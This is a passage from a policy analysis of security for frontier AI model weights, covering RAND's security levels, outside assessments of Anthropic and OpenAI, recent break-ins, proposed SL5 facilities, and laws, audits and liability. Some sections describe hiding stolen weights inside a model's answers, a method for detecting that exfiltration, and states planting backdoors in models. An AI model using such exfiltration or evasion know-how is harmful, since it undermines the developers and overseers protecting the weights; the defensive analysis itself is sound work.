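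Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is a good reason to treat the result as uncertain, but not to assume that the company's security is better than RAND thought. Reviewers without access can't see secret defenses, such as the exact limit on outgoing data, but they also can't see weaknesses, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or an administrator who approves every request.

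Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is some evidence for the lower reading. According to Faisal, the company called its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 insufficient, and treated both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together new zero-days as out of scope. It also said that no frontier developer met that bar. Excluding those state attackers has little bearing on Level 3, but excluding sophisticated insiders matters more because Level 3 covers even senior researchers, whom Anthropic might well class as sophisticated.

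Neither Faisal nor Mehta says when the reviews took place, which systems they covered or what evidence supported them. Neither specifies whether the reviewers used RAND's short 2024 benchmark or the 262 detailed controls from August 2026. A company could do well on the benchmark and still lack many of the controls.

### Why estimates of the same company differ

Outside estimates have become more favorable since 2024. That year, the consultancy Gladstone AI met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, and concluded that security at some leading labs was pitiful, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, put its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated security at frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, and a few of Anthropic's measures as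 closer to SL4.

At least part of this improvement is probably real, given the controls Anthropic added in 2025. But the estimates rest on very different evidence, from insiders' complaints to a fictional scenario, so the differences between them don't measure how much security improved.

Assessors with the same evidence can still disagree. Suppose a company has strict controls on laptops, a well-separated network and an excellent monitoring team, but lets 300 researchers copy weights to test servers. An assessor who judges the defenses as a whole might rate the company SL3. Another, who rates it by the easiest way to steal the weights, might give it SL2 because any of the 300 researchers could take a copy. A third, who leaves out insider threats as Anthropic's standard largely does, might find that the company resists outside criminals well and rate it SL3 or slightly higher.

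The second assessor is closer to RAND's definition, since a thief will look for the least protected route. But RAND let security teams depart from its 2024 benchmarks, so an assessor has to decide whether a substitute measure is good enough.

A company's level can also fall while its defenses stay the same. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and confirmation that attackers can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that takes 21 days to update its production systems, RAND's 2024 example for Level 2, would have been well ahead of attackers in 2022 but far behind them in 2026. An assessor could miss this change by relying on an old list of measures instead of starting from what criminals can do now.

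### Recent break-ins

Several incidents in 2026 offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's rating. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). In October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* (2026) that red teamers had used flaws in third-party software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging system its staff use for much of their work.

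In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model and then the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of the model's limited release.

Using a model is very different from copying its weights, and a break-in elsewhere in a company doesn't show that the intruders could have reached the weights. Still, if three people can get inside a developer, a syndicate of ten probably can too, so the company's rating depends on the defenses intruders face once inside. The Slack breach is worrying because engineers sometimes paste passwords into messages, and intruders could use those passwords to get further in.

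These incidents are a poor basis for comparing developers. A company that invites researchers to attack it will tend to have more known break-ins than one that doesn't, even if its security is better.

### How an assessor could check

The five main methods of assessment differ in cost and in how much access the company has to give.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
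| Self-assessment | Which controls the company believes it has | Errors and generous scoring |
| Reviewing documents | Whether the right policies, settings and records exist | Habits that differ from the policy; systems nobody documented |
| Interviewing staff | How people do the work, including their shortcuts | Anything staff conceal or have never noticed |
| Sampling controls | Whether the chosen controls work when the assessor looks | A failure outside the sample |
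| Simulated attacks | Whether one team can reach the weights, or a dummy copy | Routes the team didn't try; real bribes and threats |

A self-assessment can be badly wrong even when it follows a detailed list of requirements. In January 2021, the American defense contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 out of 110 points on NIST SP 800-171, a shorter list related to the catalogue RAND adapted. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was minus 142. Scores can be negative because each missing requirement subtracts up to five points. MORSECORP agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. An AI developer that overstates its security in a voluntary report may face less legal risk than a government contractor, and so have less reason to be careful.

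Checking a random sample of controls will probably reveal widespread neglect but can easily miss a single failure. If an assessor picks 60 of the 262 controls at random and ten of the 262 don't work, the chance of missing all ten is about 7 percent. If only one doesn't work, the chance of missing it is 77 percent. An assessor should therefore check the most important controls every time, such as those on exports and on copies of the weights, and sample the rest.

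The methods also work better together. An engineer might mention in an interview that her team keeps a spare checkpoint for emergencies. The assessor can then look for the server that stores it in the company's inventory and, if it isn't listed, ask the red team to try to break into it.

### What 262 controls add

A company rated "just below SL3" learns little about what to fix. With RAND's controls, an assessor could instead report that the company meets 245, partly meets ten and lacks seven, and name those seven. A second assessor could check the same entries. Disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Financial Times' informants would also be narrower, because the company could offer evidence about a particular control rather than object to the overall rating.

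Someone still has to decide how many gaps are acceptable. The US Defense Department faced this problem with SP 800-171 and now lets some contractors receive conditional certification with 88 of 110 points. They have 180 days to fix the rest, but they can't postpone certain requirements. A simple percentage would work badly for model weights, because a company could meet 261 of 262 controls and lack the one that stops researchers from making their own copies.

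The assessor therefore has to consider which attacks the missing controls would allow. Suppose two companies each lack seven controls. At the first, each gap might weaken the defense against a different attack, with other safeguards to compensate. At the second, all seven might concern contractors, leaving a route by which a technician with a badge could reach the weights. Both companies would have the same score, but only the first might deserve to be called SL3. RAND links controls to attack vectors, which makes it easier to tell these cases apart.

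### Who can check?

National security experts doubt that the US government, which would be an obvious choice, is ready to check AI developers' claims. In a survey of 111 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between late April and mid-July 2026, they said that the government lacks the ability to verify those claims (Geller, 2026, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*). They also worried that the government's dependence on the industry's expertise leaves it open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees.

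The survey measured expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than a test of what agencies can do, and its questions covered AI and national security broadly rather than model weights. The government may be better prepared to check security than most other claims about AI. Federal agencies and their contractors already assess computer systems against SP 800-53, so they would need less help from AI companies to assess controls adapted from it. They would still need permission or legal authority to access the companies' systems.

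Private reviewers are the other possibility. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to read its risk reports with almost nothing redacted and publish their disagreements. Reviewing organizations can't have a financial interest in the company. The policy requires this review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can also require a review of any risk report, but that review may stay private. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models.

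Such a review is unlikely to settle whether Anthropic meets Level 3. The reviewers receive a report and can ask questions, but the policy doesn't give them access to the company's systems. Under the policy, they should have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from assessing network security. Anthropic also commissions a separate review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy, but that review covers procedures rather than results.

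OpenAI's policy lists regular third-party security audits among the controls it may use. Reuters reports that both companies are among six that have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. An audit would show much more about whether a company meets Level 3 if the auditors could test the systems that hold the weights and checked them against RAND's controls, or others at least as detailed.

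The public will probably never see a full assessment, because a list of a developer's weaknesses would help a thief. A company could still publish a useful summary stating who did the assessment and when, which systems and insiders it covered, how much access the assessors had, and whether their red team managed to steal a dummy copy of the weights. The company could withhold the details of each weakness until it had fixed the problem.

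## Is Security Level 3 enough for today's models?

Level 3 is a sensible minimum for any frontier model but probably too low for the most capable ones, because a determined state would still have a good chance of stealing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at or just below this level, so part of the dispute is whether they should go further once they fully reach it.

### The case for a Level 3 minimum

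Developers can start on Level 3 now and remain ordinary companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that the third level of their scale for protecting algorithmic insights would probably fit within "recognizable corporate structures". Their fourth level might require isolated facilities, shielding against electronic signals and staff vetting to government standards, and companies might not manage all of that without a government's help. Insights are harder to protect than weights, so a company that can reach the third level for insights should be able to reach it for weights.

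Level 3 also covers criminal groups and insiders, the attackers a company is most likely to face. Many more criminal groups than intelligence agencies break into companies, and criminals don't need a strategic reason to choose a target. Every developer has insiders, whether or not a foreign state is interested in it.

The same measures also hinder states, which often try easy methods first. In late 2023, a Russian intelligence group known as Midnight Blizzard attacked Microsoft by trying common passwords on its accounts. One worked on an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, which even NIST's low baseline requires. The group used that account to reach the email of senior executives. It could have tried a more sophisticated attack, but that would have taken more effort and given Microsoft more chances to notice.

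A developer that wants Level 5 still needs the Level 3 measures. It also needs them first, because a Level 5 facility takes years to build and the weights need protection in the meantime.

### Why states are the harder problem

Unlike most criminal groups, a state with large data centers can run a stolen model itself, for example to find flaws in other countries' software, and can share it with its own companies. States are therefore among the most likely to steal a model or buy a stolen one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes highly capable states and sophisticated insiders in its threat model for data centers that train frontier models, because these facilities hold so much value in one place.

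Stealing a model may also cost a state less than training one. RAND puts the cost of a standard state operation (OC4) at up to $10 million. If only one in five such operations succeeded, a state would spend up to $50 million on average for each stolen model. That is less than the $78 million training cost that RAND cited for GPT-4, and newer models generally cost far more to train.

In 2023, Chinese state hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft has a large security team, but it could not determine how they got the key. A signing key is tiny compared with a weight file, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped that theft, but it might stop or slow a theft of weights.

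Level 3 still offers some protection against states, because RAND classifies operations rather than the organizations behind them. If a state hires a small criminal group to steal a model and gives it no other help, that is roughly the kind of operation Level 3 should stop. But the state can then try again with ten times the money and its own intelligence officers.

Governments could also try to deter theft, for instance by threatening sanctions. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence could help even where a developer's defenses would fail, but only if someone detects the theft and identifies the thief. In the 2023 case, the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Some of the paper's authors work for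 Irregular, a security company that could profit from several of the recommendations but does not sell deterrence.

### Would companies go further on their own?

Companies want to protect their models, but probably less than everyone else would want them to. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that market forces alone will lead to too little security.

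Part of the argument is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from an attack. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion, and a $50 million security project would lower the chance of a theft by two percentage points. On average, the project would save the developer $20 million, which is less than the project costs, but it would save the developer and the rest of the world a combined $420 million.

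Nevo gives the example of sabotage, in which a foreign state might plant a backdoor in a model to use in a future war. This would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. Theft can reduce profits, because a developer loses customers if a competitor gets its model. The gap between private and public harm is widest when a state quietly uses a stolen model for hacking or weapons research, since the developer may not lose any sales.

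Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. This matters more above Level 3, where the measures also slow researchers down.

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year program, led by the White House, to develop the tools for Level 5 so that the government or companies could use them quickly if AI became critical to national security. US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. The government would first fund small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train them. It would then build full-scale secure data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and own and run them with private partners.

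Developing security tools without having to use them avoids much of the argument over slowing AI down. But the tools don't protect anything until someone decides to use them, which has to happen before a theft. A developer may learn what a new model can do only after training it, when the weights are already on less secure machines.

### Are criminals catching up with states?

The distinction between criminals and states matters less if AI gives criminals the same abilities as states, and some recent evidence suggests it does. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google threat report on criminals who were preparing to attack many targets with a zero-day exploit. Google had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its Claude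 Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The September 2026 break-in at OpenAI, by three researchers who used Claude to help them, is further evidence of what a small team can now do.

Finding software flaws has become cheap as well. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers in widely used software, along with 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The competitors built these systems for defense, but criminals can use the same methods to look for flaws to exploit.

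If a criminal runs an open-weight model, meaning one with published weights, the developer has no account to close. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, but a criminal group doesn't need the best model to find flaws in software whose owner hasn't checked it. As open-weight models improve, they also give the group hacking capabilities that only closed models had some months earlier.

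This doesn't give a crime syndicate the capabilities of a state. In its 2024 scores, RAND judged that syndicates could already find and use zero-days, but that nine other routes to the weights were likely infeasible for them. AI helps with only some of those nine. The right-hand column below is a rough assessment, not RAND's.

| Likely infeasible for OC3 attackers in 2024 | How much AI could help them |
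|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors in algorithms or products | Somewhat: AI can write malicious code that is hard to spot, but the group still has to get it into the product |
| Extraction of weights from a model's answers | Possibly a lot: the attack depends mainly on mathematics and computing |
| Side channels | Somewhat: AI can analyze the signals, but the group may have to get close enough to record them |
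| Planted job candidates | A good deal: AI can help forge documents, disguise a face on video and do the work |
| Evading entry controls; penetrating hardware security | A little: AI can help with planning, but someone has to be there |
| Armed break-in; military takeover | Hardly at all |
| Leverage over the organization | Hardly at all: this requires power over the company |

AI mostly makes criminals faster and more successful at attacks they could already carry out. A group that once had the staff to study only one company in depth might now study ten, or try ten times as many ways to break into the same company.

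RAND defines Security Level 3 by the attackers it should stop, so if AI makes those attackers more capable, a developer needs stronger defenses to stay at that level. For example, if AI lets each of the ten professionals in a Level 3 attack do the work of five, together they can do the work of 50 people, half as many as the 100 in a standard state operation.

A fixed list of 262 controls can't adjust in this way. Some controls should remain effective. An egress limit restricts a skilled hacker as much as an unskilled one, and a decoy file works on anyone who doesn't know it is a decoy. Others, such as a deadline of several weeks for installing updates, depend on attackers being slow or short of staff. RAND would have to review these much more often than NIST revises its catalogue. NIST published the fourth revision in 2013 and the fifth in 2020, with only smaller updates since.

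Defenders can use AI too, and frontier developers have an advantage because they can use their best models before anyone else. They can search their own code for flaws and fix them before an attacker with a weaker model finds them. Nevo expects defenders in general to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because they have to test new tools, get approval and coordinate with others. A frontier developer should adopt it faster than a hospital or a water company. But it also relies on software from suppliers, which it can't always fix itself.

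### What protection above Level 3 looks like

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. They argue that at that point, a model's value would come more from the research it does inside the company than from sales to customers, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal it. Their June 2026 update has 43 controls in 10 families, far fewer than the 262 in RAND's Level 3 framework, because it covers only facilities, hardware and staffing that a company has to plan years ahead. To reach Level 5, the company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

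The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connections. There, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit caps how much data can leave an enclave, so the weights should stay inside even if other defenses fail. Anyone who needs to move more data has to carry it on encrypted drives.

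This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centers. A courier who delivers one terabyte a day moves as much data as a 93-megabit-per-second connection, but machines that train together usually have to exchange results far more often than once a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a form of training could exchange results daily on physical drives. They also leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a state. If they could, there would be less need for couriers.

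The standard's other burdens are intensive vetting and monitoring of staff, and a ban on working alone in the most sensitive areas. Its drafters are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. AI chips will need security features that take years to develop, so developers have to press chip makers for them now.

The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That may be too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the project, predicts that without a special effort AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches Level 5.

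RAND's August 2026 design has the narrower purpose of protecting finished models from the most advanced states while the models answer questions. It divides a data center into strictly separated parts and links them with data diodes, devices that physically limit data flow to one direction. An intruder who took over the part that receives questions could not send the weights back out through the same link. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components meet their specifications.

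This protection requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits would be a serious problem for a public chatbot that its developer updates constantly. RAND recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says companies could build them today with proven technologies. That is more optimistic than its 2024 view that Level 5 was out of reach, perhaps partly because these centers avoid training and research, which require frequent software changes and give many more people a reason to work near the weights. A developer would still have to protect the weights during training, before they reached such a center.

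With either approach, the developer must still send answers to users, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this, intended to help a developer move from Level 3 to Level 4.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random with a number generator that starts from a value called a seed. A separate, trusted server that knows the seed and the question can rerun the model and check whether it would have chosen the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some tokens, and the model would have been unlikely to choose the replacements. Small differences between machines also change a token occasionally, so the method estimates how likely each token is instead of requiring an exact match.

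In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the amount of data an intruder could hide undetected by more than 99.5 percent. In the researchers' example, the time to steal a one-terabyte model rises from about one day to more than 200 days. A model typically reads finished text 3 to 10 times faster than it writes new text, so checking every answer would add very roughly 10 to 33 percent to the computing needed to write them. Checking only a sample would add less.

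The method has some gaps. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has one more copy to protect. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones tested. And the method can't stop a competitor from using a model's genuine answers to train an imitation, because those answers contain nothing unusual to detect.

### Is weight security overrated?

Some of the strongest doubts about Level 3 apply to every security level. If rivals can get similar abilities without stealing the weights, developers may be spending heavily to protect an advantage that won't last long.

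The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a limit on requests per customer would have to be very low to prevent such copying. A US national security memorandum also singles out distillation, according to the security company HiddenLayer's *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*.

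Know-how can leak even more easily than answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They cite research showing that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose model came close to leading American models on several tests while apparently using about a tenth of the computing power and budget for training. The budget comparison needs care because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

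These alternatives differ in what a rival gets and what it still has to supply.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The model itself, including one the developer has never released | The model's architecture and computers to run it |
| Downloading published weights | A model that is usually some months behind | Computers to run it |
| Distillation | An imitation of what the developer offers customers | A model to train, computers to train it and many accounts |
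| Learning algorithmic insights | Better ways to build its own models, possibly for years | Large amounts of computing power, data and skilled engineers |

Theft is the only route in the table that gives a rival the best model immediately. A rival can't distill a model that the developer uses only internally. Distillation also copies less of what the developer blocks, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon gives the rival no explanation to train on. A rival that steals the weights can remove those refusals.

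Insights may be worth more than any single model to a state that can afford to train its own, because it can reuse them in each new generation, but they are nearly useless to a criminal group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer that wants to protect its insights must first secure its weights to a suitable level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Ideas leak easily, which is a reason to add protection for them, but this doesn't make the weight files any less useful to a thief.

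The critics are right that weight security can't keep a capability exclusive forever. In another RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. Measures that raise the cost of getting it, such as export controls, therefore work only for a limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to build defenses against the harm itself, especially by controlling the other things an attacker needs. The same reasoning applies to weights. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, a six-month delay gives companies time to repair their software before criminals have a similar tool.

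Weights are also easier to protect when the developer's lead is short. If open-weight models catch up in three months, the developer only has to delay a thief for about that long. With an egress limit of one megabit per second, stealing an uncompressed one-terabyte model would take about three months. Models with a longer lead, which states have the most reason to steal, would need a lower limit or a good chance of catching the thief before the transfer finishes.

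## Could the framework become a legal requirement?

Nobody has to follow RAND's framework today, because RAND is a research organization with no power to regulate. The framework's 262 controls could still become binding, probably in pieces. A legislature can write a private standard into law, a regulator can accept it as proof of compliance, and a government agency can require suppliers to meet it. Customers and insurers can put it in contracts, and a court can use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

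Payment card security took more than one of these routes. The card companies wrote the standard that Target met shortly before its 2013 breach, and they first required shops to follow it by contract. Since 2010, Nevada law has also required businesses there that accept cards to comply with the standard's current version.

### What existing laws require

The EU and three US states have passed laws that require large AI developers to address the security of weights, but none sets out detailed controls. The newest is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

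| Law | When it applies | What it requires for weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | A published framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A similar framework |
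| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 1, 2027, but the framework and audits only from January 1, 2028 | A similar framework, plus a yearly independent audit |

The EU's rules come closest to Level 3 (SL3). A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act, and a March 2025 draft of the code set RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, as the minimum security goal. Under the final code of July 2025, each company that signs sets its own goal, which must cover insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects. SL3 also covers insiders and non-state outsiders, but the code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these attackers are.

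The code also lists security measures, such as a register of every device and location that stores weights. Companies can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and RAND's controls could help them show that a substitute is good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act or face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

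The state laws leave more to the developer. According to Capitol News Illinois, the Illinois bill mirrors the laws in California and New York. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers insiders and outsiders, as Level 3 does, but a developer could address this requirement by describing defenses that would stop only amateurs. The bill doesn't define "unreleased". The natural reading includes the weights behind a public chatbot, since customers never receive them, but a developer could argue that a model already on sale has been released.

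RAND's list could fill this gap. A developer could state in its framework that it applies the 262 controls, and name any exceptions. Illinois requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so this commitment would be enforceable, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the same requirement gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid committing to specific controls, since a lapse in any one of them would violate the framework. A violation would be hard to prove if the framework promised only "strong security."

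Illinois developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". RAND's list is not yet any of these, but it could become a national standard if NIST adopted it, or a consensus practice if most frontier developers did.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so if the framework is vague, the audit will be too. The Act requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't mention expertise in network security.

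The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. In Illinois, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury, or catastrophic harm. A crime syndicate could therefore steal a developer's best model, and the developer would have no duty under the Act to tell the state. The public record of thefts, already thin, might not improve much.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the Act gives victims no right to sue for violations.

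### Will NIST absorb RAND's list?

NIST is developing its own adaptations of the same catalogue, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses. Four are for organizations that use or adapt AI, including AI agents. The fifth, "Security Controls for SI Developers", is the closest to RAND's framework, and NIST lists model weights among the components that the overlays will address.

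The work has moved slowly. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of one overlay in January 2026. That outline covers predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts instead of generating text. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's project page had no draft of the overlay for developers.

NIST is more likely to incorporate parts of RAND's list than to compete with it. Both start from the same numbered controls, so NIST's staff can compare the texts line by line and borrow RAND's wording where it helps. RAND's list should be most useful where NIST has little to build on. An earlier RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared the 126 measures for Levels 2 to 4 with five sets of existing standards, including SP 800-53. It found no detailed standards for several measures, including monitoring how people and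 programs interact with weights, and noted that existing standards don't cover egress limiters.

The two documents would still differ in purpose. NIST designs its overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so the version for developers will probably include precautions against sabotage and outages as well as theft. Because NIST doesn't define its baselines by attacker, a company could follow the whole overlay and still not know whether it could stop a crime syndicate. RAND or an assessor could answer that question by marking which NIST controls matter for Level 3 and adding the ones NIST leaves out.

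A NIST overlay wouldn't bind private developers unless a law or contract required them to follow it. Its main legal advantage over RAND's list would be its status as a national standard, because state laws such as the Illinois Act already direct developers to consider national standards.

### The White House commitments

The US government has also obtained voluntary commitments directly from developers, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

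The White House does not appear to have named a standard for protecting weights. In auditing, "internal controls" usually means a company's procedures for managing itself, such as who approves a decision and who checks it, though the term could include security controls like RAND's. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so until January they and the companies will have to agree on what to measure. RAND's list is one of the few they could use for weights without writing their own.

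Secrecy makes the government's approach hard to judge. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticized the strategy as ad hoc. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration still had not released its framework for AI models. The unanswered questions it listed included which models the framework covers and who has access to the framework. If the January standards are also secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether they are stricter or weaker than Level 3.

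A company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to ignore voluntary commitments to the government, even though no court could enforce them. Tucker reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting those contracts.

### Contracts, insurance and the courts

Government contracts could make RAND's list binding without a new law. A clause in defense contracts requires contractors that handle sensitive information to follow NIST SP 800-171. The Defense Department has also published the *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, on adapting security controls to the AI systems the department buys, develops and uses. A contract clause for frontier models could require RAND's controls in the same way.

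The clause would have to cover the systems where developers build their models. Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies can use several frontier models through cloud services the government has already approved. Developers can therefore sell to agencies without applying all the government's security controls to their development systems. A thief could take the weights from those systems, however well the cloud service protects the government's copy.

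Private contracts could have a similar effect. A cloud company could require Level 3 before it hosts another company's model, or a bank could require it before buying a customized model. But most customers care more about their own data than about the developer's weights, so they have limited reason to pay extra for this protection.

Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay for losses. They often ask applicants about specific safeguards, and a company that answers falsely can lose its coverage. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack, saying the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask about RAND's controls in the same way. But pricing a policy would be much harder, because there is no record of confirmed weight thefts from which to estimate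 the risk, and the harm from one theft could exceed what any insurer would cover.

If a thief used a stolen model to hurt people, the victims might sue the developer for negligence. A court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and RAND's list of controls could serve as evidence. A developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors lacked the same controls. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried them. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

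In a later case, Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average, including harm to other people. The $50 million security project in the earlier example would cost the developer more than it saved, but a court applying this test would also count the much larger harm to everyone else. The court could then find that a developer was careless to skip the project.

Victims would still have to discover that the attacker used a stolen model, then show that the missing control would probably have stopped the theft, both of which would be hard. RAND links controls to attack vectors, which could help with the second task. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that courts face more uncertainty about liability without agreed standards. It proposes that NIST and other agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires,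 much as the US government does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens.

A legislature could also reward companies that adopt a recognized list of security controls. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense against some data breach lawsuits if they follow an established framework, such as SP 800-53. The law covers personal information, not model weights. A similar law for weights would give developers a reason to adopt specific controls, which the Illinois Act largely does not do.

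### Four ways to enforce security

Mitch and colleagues studied how the US enforces security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, then described four ways to strengthen security at AI developers. Their report came out before the 262 controls, so by Level 3 they mean the level on the 2024 scale.

| Approach | How it would use RAND's levels | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
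|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a law and a federal agency enforces it | Level 3 as a possible baseline; Levels 3 and 4 as the general aim of stricter goals | Covers every high-risk developer; can set the highest bar | Highest cost to industry; government may lack expertise |
| Agencies may use only models from authorized developers | Levels 1 to 3 for less sensitive uses, Level 4 or 5 for others | Can build on existing purchasing rules; developers can opt out | Misses developers that don't sell to the government; strict rules may drive others away |
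| An industry group certifies its members | The 2024 report as one source of requirements | Uses developers' expertise; companies may take more ownership of the rules | Weak incentive to join; members may favor lenient rules |
| Companies regulate themselves with government help | As a starting point for new standards | No mandatory burden; help where companies need it | Uneven security across the industry |

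The report leaves the choice of enforcement type to policymakers. It recommends that they base it mainly on how dangerous they think frontier AI could become and whether they trust market incentives to manage the danger. Too little public data was available on security in the other industries to show which type works best.

Its examples suggest that voluntary rules and self-assessments often fall short. NERC, an industry body, ran voluntary standards for the electric grid for years, but some companies did not fully comply. NERC itself asked Congress for the power to penalize them, and got it in 2005. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication.

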